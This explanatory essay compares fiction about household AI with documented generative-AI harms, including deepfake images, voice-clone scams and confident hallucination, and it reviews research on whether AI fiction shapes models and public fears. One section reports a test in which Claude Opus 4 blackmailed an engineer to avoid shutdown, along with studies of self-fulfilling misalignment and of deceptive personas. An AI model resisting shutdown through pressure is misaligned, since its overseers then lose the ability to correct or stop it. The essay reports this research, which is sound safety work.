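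The fake sex video in *AfrAId* doesn't count as a prediction, because the film came out a year after the Almendralejo case. The well-known stories therefore missed both sexual images of children and toys or chatbots that talk to children about sex. Film-makers have good reasons to avoid showing a child in such a scene. The closest example is in *Child's Play*, where children teach the doll to swear and it learns violence from a horror film they let it watch.

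Failed age checks are missing from the fiction for a different reason. Bradbury's nursery reads the children's minds, and Gemma pairs M3GAN with Cady personally, so both machines can identify the child they are dealing with. Real products often can't identify a user as a child. Replika is officially for adults, but GovTech reports that it asks for a user's age only once, at sign-up, and accepts the answer. In November 2026, child-safety groups found many Amazon listings that advertised a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as between 16 and 18, according to Daily Voice.

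A reliable age check would keep some children away from adult products, but it wouldn't fix a product that treats children badly even when it has their age. Meta's internal rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with users the company knew could be children. In 2023, Snap's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In 2025, Miko 3 told PIRG's researchers to look for matches in the kitchen drawer or near the fireplace, with its user's age set to 5.

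## Which real harms did fiction hardly tell?

Most reported victims of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) had never used the tool that harmed them, including the girls in Almendralejo, whose fake nude images were made with an app. In stories about household AI, a capable machine usually acts for itself and hurts its owner. False answers, fake sexual images and cloned voices don't fit that pattern, and household fiction gave very little warning of them.

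### How does generative AI usually cause harm?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of the researchers independently coded whom each incident harmed, how, and every failure that contributed, then settled every disagreement by discussion. If a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

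| Failure | Incidents | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Someone uses AI to harm others |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | Developers take data without proper consent |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | Someone uses AI where others expect human work |
| Hallucination | 56 | The AI presents false claims as facts |
| Failure to comply with contextual norms | 36 | The output doesn't suit the situation, for example because it is gibberish |
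| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | A safety feature fails or creates a new problem |

The table leaves out eight rarer or more technical failures, and an incident could involve more than one type of failure. Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents and hallucination to about 11%. None of the 14 failures is a machine pursuing its own aims, although the study was done too early to include the agents that deleted people's files in 2026.

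Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI. The most common harm was to people's autonomy, often through impersonation, and all but one of these cases harmed someone other than the user. When users were harmed, the most common cause was the AI's hallucinations.

Li and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the victim was usually the person using the system and most of the harm was unintended. The earlier team used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain part of the difference, but Li and colleagues attribute it to generative AI itself. If they are right, the plot in which a machine hurts its owner fits older kinds of AI better than chatbots and image generators.

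Later counts also find a great deal of deliberate misuse. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributed 35% of all incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors are still the largest group in the current version. But the ranking depends on the dataset. In *RiskNet* (2026), which was built from news reports, the largest category was AI that wasn't capable or robust enough, with 19.8% of incidents. Fraud was third, with 11.8%.

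Many of these cases have nothing to do with home life. Criminals have impersonated company executives, and lawyers have given courts citations that a chatbot made up. Li and colleagues warn that the databases may overrepresent deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) because deepfakes are sensational and easy to understand.

### Confident error

Late-2026 models still guess, some far more often than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the test questions it couldn't answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

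Each percentage is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. A model with a much lower hallucination rate can therefore give more false answers overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model answers 90% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest, or 5.9% of all questions. A second model answers only 40% correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the rest, or 6.6% of all questions.

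Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that the usual tests encourage models to guess. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one in four chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore also train them to guess.

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He became paranoid and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (2026), which draws on a collection of 1,126 incidents, classifies this as a "lethal hallucination", although the man survived and his doctors never saw the conversation. When his doctors asked ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide without a specific health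 warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been chemically correct but disastrous when applied to food.

A hallucination can also hurt someone who took no part in the conversation. The law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about sexual harassment by professors, and it named another law professor, Jonathan Turley, citing a Washington Post article that didn't exist.

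Fiction mostly leaves out confident error because its machines are good at their jobs, as Noessel found for AI on screen. Scalzi, in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, traces this to the monsters on which film-makers based their machines, none of which are stupid. The Terminator is a golem, the machines in *The Matrix* are vampires, and Samantha in *Her* is Galatea, the statue that comes to life. Scalzi also calls current AI less intelligent than a chicken, but that no longer fits the best models, which solve very hard problems and still sometimes make up facts. This combination is awkward to write. Audiences understand a genius or a fool, but a character who is brilliant in one scene and wrong in the next, with no change of manner, looks like a mistake in the script.

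Some writers did imagine machines making mistakes. In Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965), told through letters and official forms, Walter Child returns a defective copy of *Kim* to his book club. The club sends him *Kidnapped*, and he refuses to pay the $4.98. The debt goes to a collection agency and then to a court, where the computerised records turn an unpaid bill for *Kidnapped*, by Robert Louis Stevenson, into a kidnapping. Since Stevenson is dead, the crime becomes murder, and Child is sentenced to death. The governor pardons him, but the message system returns the pardon for lack of a routing number.

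Dickson's story has a real parallel. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had described him as the convicted murderer of two of his sons. The answer also included correct details about his family. Nobody arrested him, and the cause was different. Dickson's computers misread a real record and pass the mistake on, whereas a language model can produce a false accusation from only a name. The story is therefore an outcome match. It more closely matches cases where people trust a machine's output without reading it, since an official with the time and authority to look at the file would have saved Child.

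In Stanisław Lem's "Trurl's Machine", from *The Cyberiad* (1965), an enormous thinking machine insists that two and two make seven. The machine is confidently wrong, but it does its damage by breaking loose and chasing its inventor because he won't agree, and nobody is harmed by believing its answer.

Douglas Adams wrote about ordinary customers using unreliable machines. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1978 on radio, 1979 as a novel), a drinks dispenser examines each customer's taste buds and metabolism but always serves the same liquid, which is almost completely unlike tea. In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), Arthur Dent's request for proper tea occupies the ship's computer just as an enemy attacks.

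The Guide, an electronic reference book, causes deaths through an error in its entry on the planet Traal. The entry says that certain ravenous beasts make a good meal for visiting tourists, when it should say that they make a good meal of them. Families of the dead sue the publishers, who maintain that the Guide is right and reality is wrong. Adams described a consumer information product that kills people through a confident error, and the resulting lawsuit, more than forty years before families sued OpenAI. But he tells it as a joke, and the error is a human misprint, so this is another case where only the outcome matches.

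### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. According to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, Elon Musk, who owns X and Grok's developer, xAI, at first joined in by reposting generated images of himself and others in bikinis.

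The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an analysis that used AI classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million images in 11 days. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

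The 3 million figure has little sampling error, but not all of those images are abuse. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual poses. It didn't look at users' requests, so the total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people who don't exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out. The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images showed children. That estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction. Errors by the software that sorted the images could move it further.

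On 9 January, xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok. The restrictions didn't end the problem. Atherton lists an incident from 30 January in which users asked Grok to remove the redactions from photographs of women and children in the Jeffrey Epstein files, and Grok reportedly generated images in response. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

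Regulators have moved more slowly than users did. Ofcom (2026), which enforces Britain's online safety law, warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October it was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026, almost a year after the episode. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed the new ban or only had to enforce its existing law, which requires large platforms to deal with such risks. The European Commission's investigation under that law is a test of whether enforcing it is enough.

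The Grok images were unusually visible. Elsewhere, people often make such images of someone they know and share them privately. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that a scandal over sexual deepfakes in South Korea in August 2024 involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and that over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

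Like the girls in Almendralejo, these victims don't fit the usual plot, and neither does a machine that simply supplies what its users ask for. The usual ending, in which the family switches off the house or destroys the doll, wouldn't work either, because switching off Grok wouldn't remove a picture that strangers have already saved.

Television did tell a version of this story, set in space. In the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Hollow Pursuits" (1990), a shy engineer uses the holodeck, a room that simulates people and places, to create copies of his colleagues, including women who adore him. In "Galaxy's Child" (1991), the scientist Leah Brahms is furious to discover that a man on the crew keeps an affectionate simulation of her. The closest of the three is the *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* episode "Meridian" (1994), in which a customer pays a bar owner for a private simulation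 of Kira Nerys, an officer who has rejected him, and the bar owner tries to scan her without her knowledge.

These episodes match the real harm in its cause, since in both an ordinary user takes a real person's likeness without asking and the technology works as its makers intended. But the copies stay in one room, whereas Grok's pictures appeared in public. The first two episodes also show a good deal of sympathy for the man, and Leah Brahms ends up on friendly terms with the man who used her likeness.

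### A relative's voice on the phone

By training on recordings of many speakers, a voice-cloning program learns how voices differ. It then converts a short sample of a new voice into a set of numbers that describes it, and uses them to read any typed text aloud in that voice. In January 2023, researchers at Microsoft described a system that needed only three seconds of speech, less than most people post online in a single video.

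A scammer can use such a program to call a parent in a child's voice. Atherton's list of incidents includes a $13,000 extortion scam in March 2026 against a Washington man who heard what seemed to be his daughter, and a fake kidnapping call two months later to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area. In Indore, India, someone lost about $2,000 to a caller who sounded like a relative.

No reliable figure exists for how often this happens. Raza writes that scams against families make up a larger share of reported voice-clone incidents than attacks on companies. The best-known deepfake fraud, however, targeted a company, the engineering firm Arup, where an employee transferred $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Families rarely record the scam call, so usually nobody can check whether the voice was a clone. Criminals were impersonating grandchildren in trouble long before AI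 could imitate them, and a frightened grandparent on a bad line may mistake a stranger's voice for a grandchild's. Atherton therefore uses words such as "purported" and "reportedly" in titles.

The families never chose the product, so they can't protect themselves by reading its safety information. Its maker may have little reason to warn anyone. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose to investors. In 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation, the company disclosed no risk of that type before the incident or in its next report. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the losses fall on the victims and rarely reach the company. The study excluded many AI makers, including OpenAI, because they weren't listed.

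In household fiction, a fake voice usually comes from the machine, as when AIA forges a boyfriend's apology in *AfrAId*. In real scams, a thief uses the AI as a tool, which makes the AI less interesting to a screenwriter. Fiction has plenty of con artists, but most of their appeal is their skill at impersonation, and cloning software makes that skill unnecessary.

The clearest exception is *The Terminator* (1984), in which the killer robot phones Sarah Connor using her mother's voice, and she tells it where she is hiding. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a second robot answers the phone in the voice of a boy's foster mother. The robot protecting the boy exposes it by asking about the family dog under a false name. A similar check would work against real scammers, and police now advise families to agree on a password or ask something only the real relative would know. The scenes are a good warning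 about the method, but they don't quite match the harm, because the robots want to find and kill someone, whereas real scammers want money.

Among household stories, Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* comes closest to depicting deepfakes. Before the men replace Joanna Eberhart with a robot, one of them sketches her and another gets her to record long lists of words, supposedly for a study of accents. Levin saw that ordinary men might use a woman's face and voice to make an obedient copy of her. But the men murder the woman they copy, so the novel doesn't show her living with the consequences, as victims of real deepfakes must.

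### Do the exceptions change the verdict?

Some fiction did depict these harms, including famous works such as *Star Trek* and *The Terminator*. But a search through thousands of stories for a known harm will usually turn up a few examples, and a harm found in only a handful of them was still hardly told. Most of these exceptions also concern spaceships, a war machine or a government office rather than household AI.

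Fiction about household AI therefore missed all three harms. For fiction as a whole, that conclusion is strongest for hallucination. Dickson and Adams blame clerical mistakes, and Lem's machine never persuades anyone. None of these stories shows a person getting hurt by trusting an answer that a machine made up. The conclusion is weakest for sexual copies of real people, because *Star Trek* got both the act and the motive right three decades early. It did not show the real scale, which was millions of images in under two weeks.

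Fiction does include the broader idea of people using an obedient machine to harm others. Joe's customers do it in Leinster's story, and so does the retired burglar in *Robot & Frank*. But these stories usually follow the person with the machine, and the audience of *Robot & Frank* hopes the burglar will get away with it.

Researchers also paid little attention to deepfakes that harm ordinary people. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 276 of them, or 71%, dealt with fake videos of public figures. Only one dealt mainly with sexual images that people make of others they know, and none with warning someone during a live call. Raza attributes the imbalance to habit, the legal and ethical difficulty of collecting such images, and the greater publicity that a fake politician attracts. The real imbalance may be smaller, because Raza sorted the papers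 largely by keyword and the search covered few papers from security conferences. Still, the finding suggests that the gap in fiction is part of a wider habit of imagining famous victims.

People also didn't need stories to learn about hallucination. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), much the same team that counted the 499 incidents, surveyed 960 Americans using short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as hallucinations, but often unaware of failures that happen earlier, including in how developers collect and use data. Failures in collecting and using data were the second most common kind among the 499 incidents, and hardly any well-known stories are about them either. In the *Black Mirror* episode "Joan Is Awful", a streaming service turns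 a customer's private life into an AI-generated drama because she accepted its terms. The episode came out in June 2023, when artists were already suing the makers of image generators.

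## Did the stories predict these products or help to make them?

A story can resemble a later product because the author foresaw the product, because its builders copied the story, or because the author and builders drew on the same earlier technology. Only the first is a prediction. Grading a story as a cause match doesn't establish which of these happened, because the grade is based only on harms and their causes.

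A story that came out before anything like the product existed may have predicted it, but the builders may also have read the story, so dates help only a little. Better evidence of copying includes design documents, remarks that builders made at the time and shared details that serve no purpose. Any talking assistant needs a voice, so a voice in both the story and the product proves little, whereas a real assistant named Samantha would be hard to explain without *Her*. The story and the product may also share a source, and the best evidence for that is what the author had seen or used before writing. For *Her*, there is some evidence of prediction, copying and a common source.

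### The chatbot behind *Her*

Spike Jonze got the idea for *Her* from a real chatbot. About ten years before the film, he followed a link in an online article and exchanged messages with a program he remembered as Alice Bot. At a 2013 press conference published by PopEntertainment Archives, he said he felt a "buzz" because it seemed to be listening, but the impression of intelligence soon wore off. The program, ALICE, matched what a user typed to stored patterns and returned a scripted reply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oscars 2014* (2014), Jonze would probably have dropped the story if it had only been about a man and a program. He kept going because it let him write about how hard intimacy is for any two people.

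Others had become attached to chatbots long before *Her*. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was horrified to find students and staff confiding at length in his program ELIZA, which mostly turned their own statements into questions. The New York Times' *The Sad and Dangerous Reality Behind 'Her'* (2025), an essay from the company that hosted ALICE, reports that at least a quarter of the more than 100 billion messages sent to its chatbots over two decades were attempts at romance or sex. Many of those messages came after *Her*, so some users may have been imitating the film, but it can't have influenced the people who confided in ELIZA.

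The attachment in *Her* therefore owes a good deal to technology that already existed. Jonze showed more foresight in imagining a fluent assistant that sorts a man's email before he falls in love with it, at a time when real chatbots quickly lost track of the conversation. He doesn't claim to have predicted ChatGPT. At a conference in June 2026, he said that today's chatbots resemble Samantha only "on the surface", because he had wanted the audience to feel that she had a will of her own. Gizmodo's *Spike Jonze, Filmmaker Behind ‘Her,’ Warns of ‘Manipulative’ AI Chatbot Design* reports that he also said it is manipulative for AIs to pretend to be human.

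### Did OpenAI copy the film?

In September 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film, Fortune reported, and he called its picture of how people would use AI "incredibly prophetic", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That same month he asked Scarlett Johansson, who voices Samantha, to become a voice of ChatGPT, but she declined. By her account, he said that her voice could comfort people and help them get used to AI.

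On 13 May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which could hold a fluent spoken conversation, and Altman posted the single word "her". Johansson said she was shocked and angry that ChatGPT's Sky voice sounded so much like her that her closest friends couldn't tell the difference. Fortune reported that her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May but denied imitating her.

The dates support OpenAI's account of how it chose the actor behind Sky. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions within a week. The five chosen actors recorded in June and July, and Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* checked this account against documents, recordings and interviews. The casting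 flier specified "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices. The Sky actor's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film, and the actor's natural voice in an early test sounded identical to Sky.

NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that researchers at Arizona State University used software to compare Johansson's voice with ChatGPT's Sky voice and found a striking resemblance. That supports her complaint about how Sky sounded, but it can't show whether anyone intended the likeness, since a company looking for a warm, engaging woman's voice could easily choose someone who sounds like her.

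Altman's second approach to Johansson, three days before the launch, is harder to explain. A lawyer told The Washington Post that OpenAI would have to account for it if the likeness was unintended. The people who wrote the casting flier could also have had Samantha in mind without naming her. Johansson didn't sue, so no court has examined the evidence.

Altman used the film *Her* to present the product, and he wanted the film's star, Scarlett Johansson, to voice it. There is no good evidence that OpenAI hired Sky's actor to imitate her. The company also deliberately departed from the film's plot. It hired a film director to help develop ChatGPT's personality, and the director helped write a reply for users who asked it to be their girlfriend: "consider me a cheerleader not a participant".

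Some Replika users had fallen in love with their chatbots before ChatGPT could speak, so copying *Her* can't be the main reason people became attached to chatbots. The film may have strengthened the attachment by making a warm, human-sounding voice seem like the obvious goal.

### Alexa and the *Star Trek* computer

The case that the product copied fiction is stronger for Amazon's Alexa. Amazon executives have repeatedly named the Enterprise's computer in Star Trek as their model. The crew talk to it from anywhere on the ship, much as a family can talk to a smart speaker from across the kitchen. In 2017, Amazon also began letting owners wake the speaker by saying "Computer", as the crew do, although the speaker didn't need that particular wake word to work.

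But engineers didn't need *Star Trek* to think of talking to machines. Bell Labs had a machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952, fourteen years before the series began, and IBM demonstrated one that understood 16 words in 1962. Amazon also has a commercial reason to link its speaker with a popular show. Its account is good evidence that the series gave its staff a shared goal, but weaker evidence that nobody would have built the product without the series.

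Unlike Amazon's version, the original ship's computer doesn't sell anything, and no retailer keeps recordings of the crew. The privacy failures of smart speakers come mostly from a business model that doesn't exist in the series.

The Conversation describes a "sci-fi feedback loop", in which technology inspires fiction that then inspires more technology. The designer of the Palm Pilot's operating system said the bridge of the Enterprise influenced its interface. Such examples show that copying happens, but they come from people who remember an influence. They leave out engineers who took nothing from fiction and any who did but have forgotten.

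For *What AI Researchers Read* (2023), Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard went beyond famous examples and interviewed AI researchers about their reading. They found that literature could affect researchers' choice of career and how they thought and talked about their work. This influence wouldn't appear in a design document and is very hard to trace to a particular product. For example, a childhood love of robot stories may lead someone to work on AI, but that wouldn't necessarily explain why a toy bear talks about knives.

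### Can a story change how people use a chatbot?

Fiction could also affect a product through its users. Someone who expects a companion may treat a chatbot like one, whatever its designers intended.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested part of this idea. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults without AI expertise to watch either no video or one of three, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The videos were all under five minutes and had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same basic explanation of how the models learn. Participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

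People who watched the companion video credited language models with more of a mind than the other groups did. The machine and tool videos didn't change these beliefs, but they affected other attitudes, such as trust in the models' answers. Nine months later, a second study with 604 people produced the same main result. It also found that people who saw the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

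In an earlier experiment, published in 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some of their 310 participants that a chatbot cared about them, others that it was manipulative and the rest that it had no motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and empathetic, even though everyone in a given comparison used the same system. The effect was stronger with a language model than with a simpler, scripted program.

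Users' expectations can also change the conversation. Scientific American describes a feedback loop in the 2023 study, in which users who expected manipulation helped bring out hostile replies. A chatbot tends to answer a suspicious message differently from an affectionate one, so a fan of *Her* who greets it like a lover could make it sound more like Samantha, even if no engineer copied the film.

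Neither experiment used a film or a novel, though. Viewers know that Samantha is invented, so *Her* might persuade them less than a factual video would. But it might persuade them more, because they spend two hours with a sympathetic character rather than five minutes watching an explanation.

### Do models learn to misbehave from science fiction?

The newest claim is that stories can shape a chatbot even when no designer or user has them in mind, because the model learns from text that includes them. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's analysis of about 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model, roughly a third of which were fiction. But books were only a small part of LLaMA's training text, and most novels have nothing to do with AI.

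Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives an example of how descriptions of AI could shape a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Similarly, a model trained on enough text about AIs that lie or resist being switched off might do the same when it is in the role of an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means behaviour that goes against what people intend.

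Anthropic has blamed science fiction for some of its models' behaviour. In up to 96% of runs of a test with an invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, argue that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared it to act as an agent. They suggest that it therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what its earlier training suggested an AI would do. They think it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a different character.

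Anthropic then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was designed around blackmail. Training on a large set of them, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, though the company had also changed other parts of its training.

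This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Chats in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also sharply reduced misbehaviour, but that doesn't mean a shortage of such chats on the internet had caused it. Anthropic's public explanation also covers more than science fiction. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes the company as referring to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would include news articles and safety research.

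### What happens when researchers change the training text?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested for a causal link more directly by training small language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most text about AI removed, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AIs in risky situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

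The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They had based the artificial documents on some of these scenarios. Others came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
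| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, so what people write about AI can affect a model's behaviour. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the textbook scenarios. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which lasted through the kind of further training that turns a model into an assistant. After that training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made 9% misaligned choices, against 34% for the ordinary one. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one after the further training.

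The experiment is weaker evidence about fiction than about text on AI in general. The artificial documents included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and lectures. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself, adding a kind and steadfast AI companion to out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but these stories worked much less well than documents about specific risks. The researchers suggest this is because most of a novel is plot and scenery, or because small models can't apply a lesson from a friendly companion to a decision about deceiving their developers.

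In March 2026, OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model about the size of its o4-mini, as described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* It trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, without any safety training. On the two-choice scenarios, the versions still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original study. In more realistic chats and agent tasks, the differences mostly disappeared, and the version trained on documents about bad AIs sometimes behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

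Anthropic, by contrast, found that its improvements survived later training. But unlike OpenAI's, that training was aimed at avoiding harm, so it may have reinforced the good examples. The two companies also used different documents and models, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

Later training can outweigh much earlier text. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for choosing trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before, so asking a model about its values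 may not reveal such a change.

This result fits an argument by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* says a model's behaviour depends mostly on what its developers reward after it has learned from the internet. Models that learn to complete difficult tasks by any means may ignore instructions without having absorbed any stories about rebellion. The group has an interest in the answer, since critics have accused it of teaching AIs to misbehave through its scenarios. It replies that one more story makes little difference among all the text ever written.

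Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has studied self-fulfilling misalignment, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match safety researchers' earlier predictions. Those researchers may have been right, others may now look only for what they predicted, or the models may have learned from their writing. Some evidence supports the last explanation. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because its training text included published transcripts of the company's safety research.

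That text was research, not science fiction. No experiment described here has removed only the novels and films about AI and kept the papers and news articles, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from fiction. The best-understood failures of household AI, such as chatbots' flattery and the emptying of Summer Yue's inbox, can be explained without fiction.

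## Do these stories change what the public fears?

Many critics of dystopian fiction say it distracts people from the harms AI already causes, so that someone worried about a robot uprising has less attention for leaked chats or a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Others say the same stories help people understand real harms by giving them a picture of something abstract. Experiments so far give little support to the distraction claim. There is better evidence that people use stories to think and talk about AI, but not that doing so helps them recognise the documented harms.

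### What would count as distraction?

Jennifer Chubb and colleagues asked specialists about stories of AI for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, and many thought that those in popular culture distract the public from what the technology can currently do. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, which doesn't make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* reports that a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar complaint about experts' warnings of human extinction, calling such "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive. However, evidence about films may not apply to expert warnings, or vice versa.

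*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each of them. For example, talk of extinction might coincide with a boom in AI investment without causing it, and the boom might not reduce work on current harms. For fiction, the crucial step is the claim that stories make people less concerned about present harms. Evidence that a film makes people fear a takeover doesn't establish this, because people can worry about both.

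An experiment can test this by randomly assigning people to see either a dystopian story or something else, then asking both groups about present harms. Less concern among those who saw the story would support the claim that stories distract people from these harms, while more concern, or more skill at recognising a harm, would support the claim that stories help people understand them. If both groups gave the same answers, the story would have had no measurable effect.

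### Do warnings of doom crowd out present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people, using news headlines instead of stories. Some participants saw five headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a short introduction. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

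Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much impact they would have. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
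|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

People who read about catastrophe became more inclined to think AI could cause one. In February, they also became more inclined to think it could cause immediate harms, so the reading did not distract them from those harms.

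The only sign of distraction came in May, when the catastrophe headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of 69 tests would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for multiple tests, the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in June. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.40, so a June drop as large as May's is unlikely.

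In June, all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so. The headlines about catastrophes didn't change that order.

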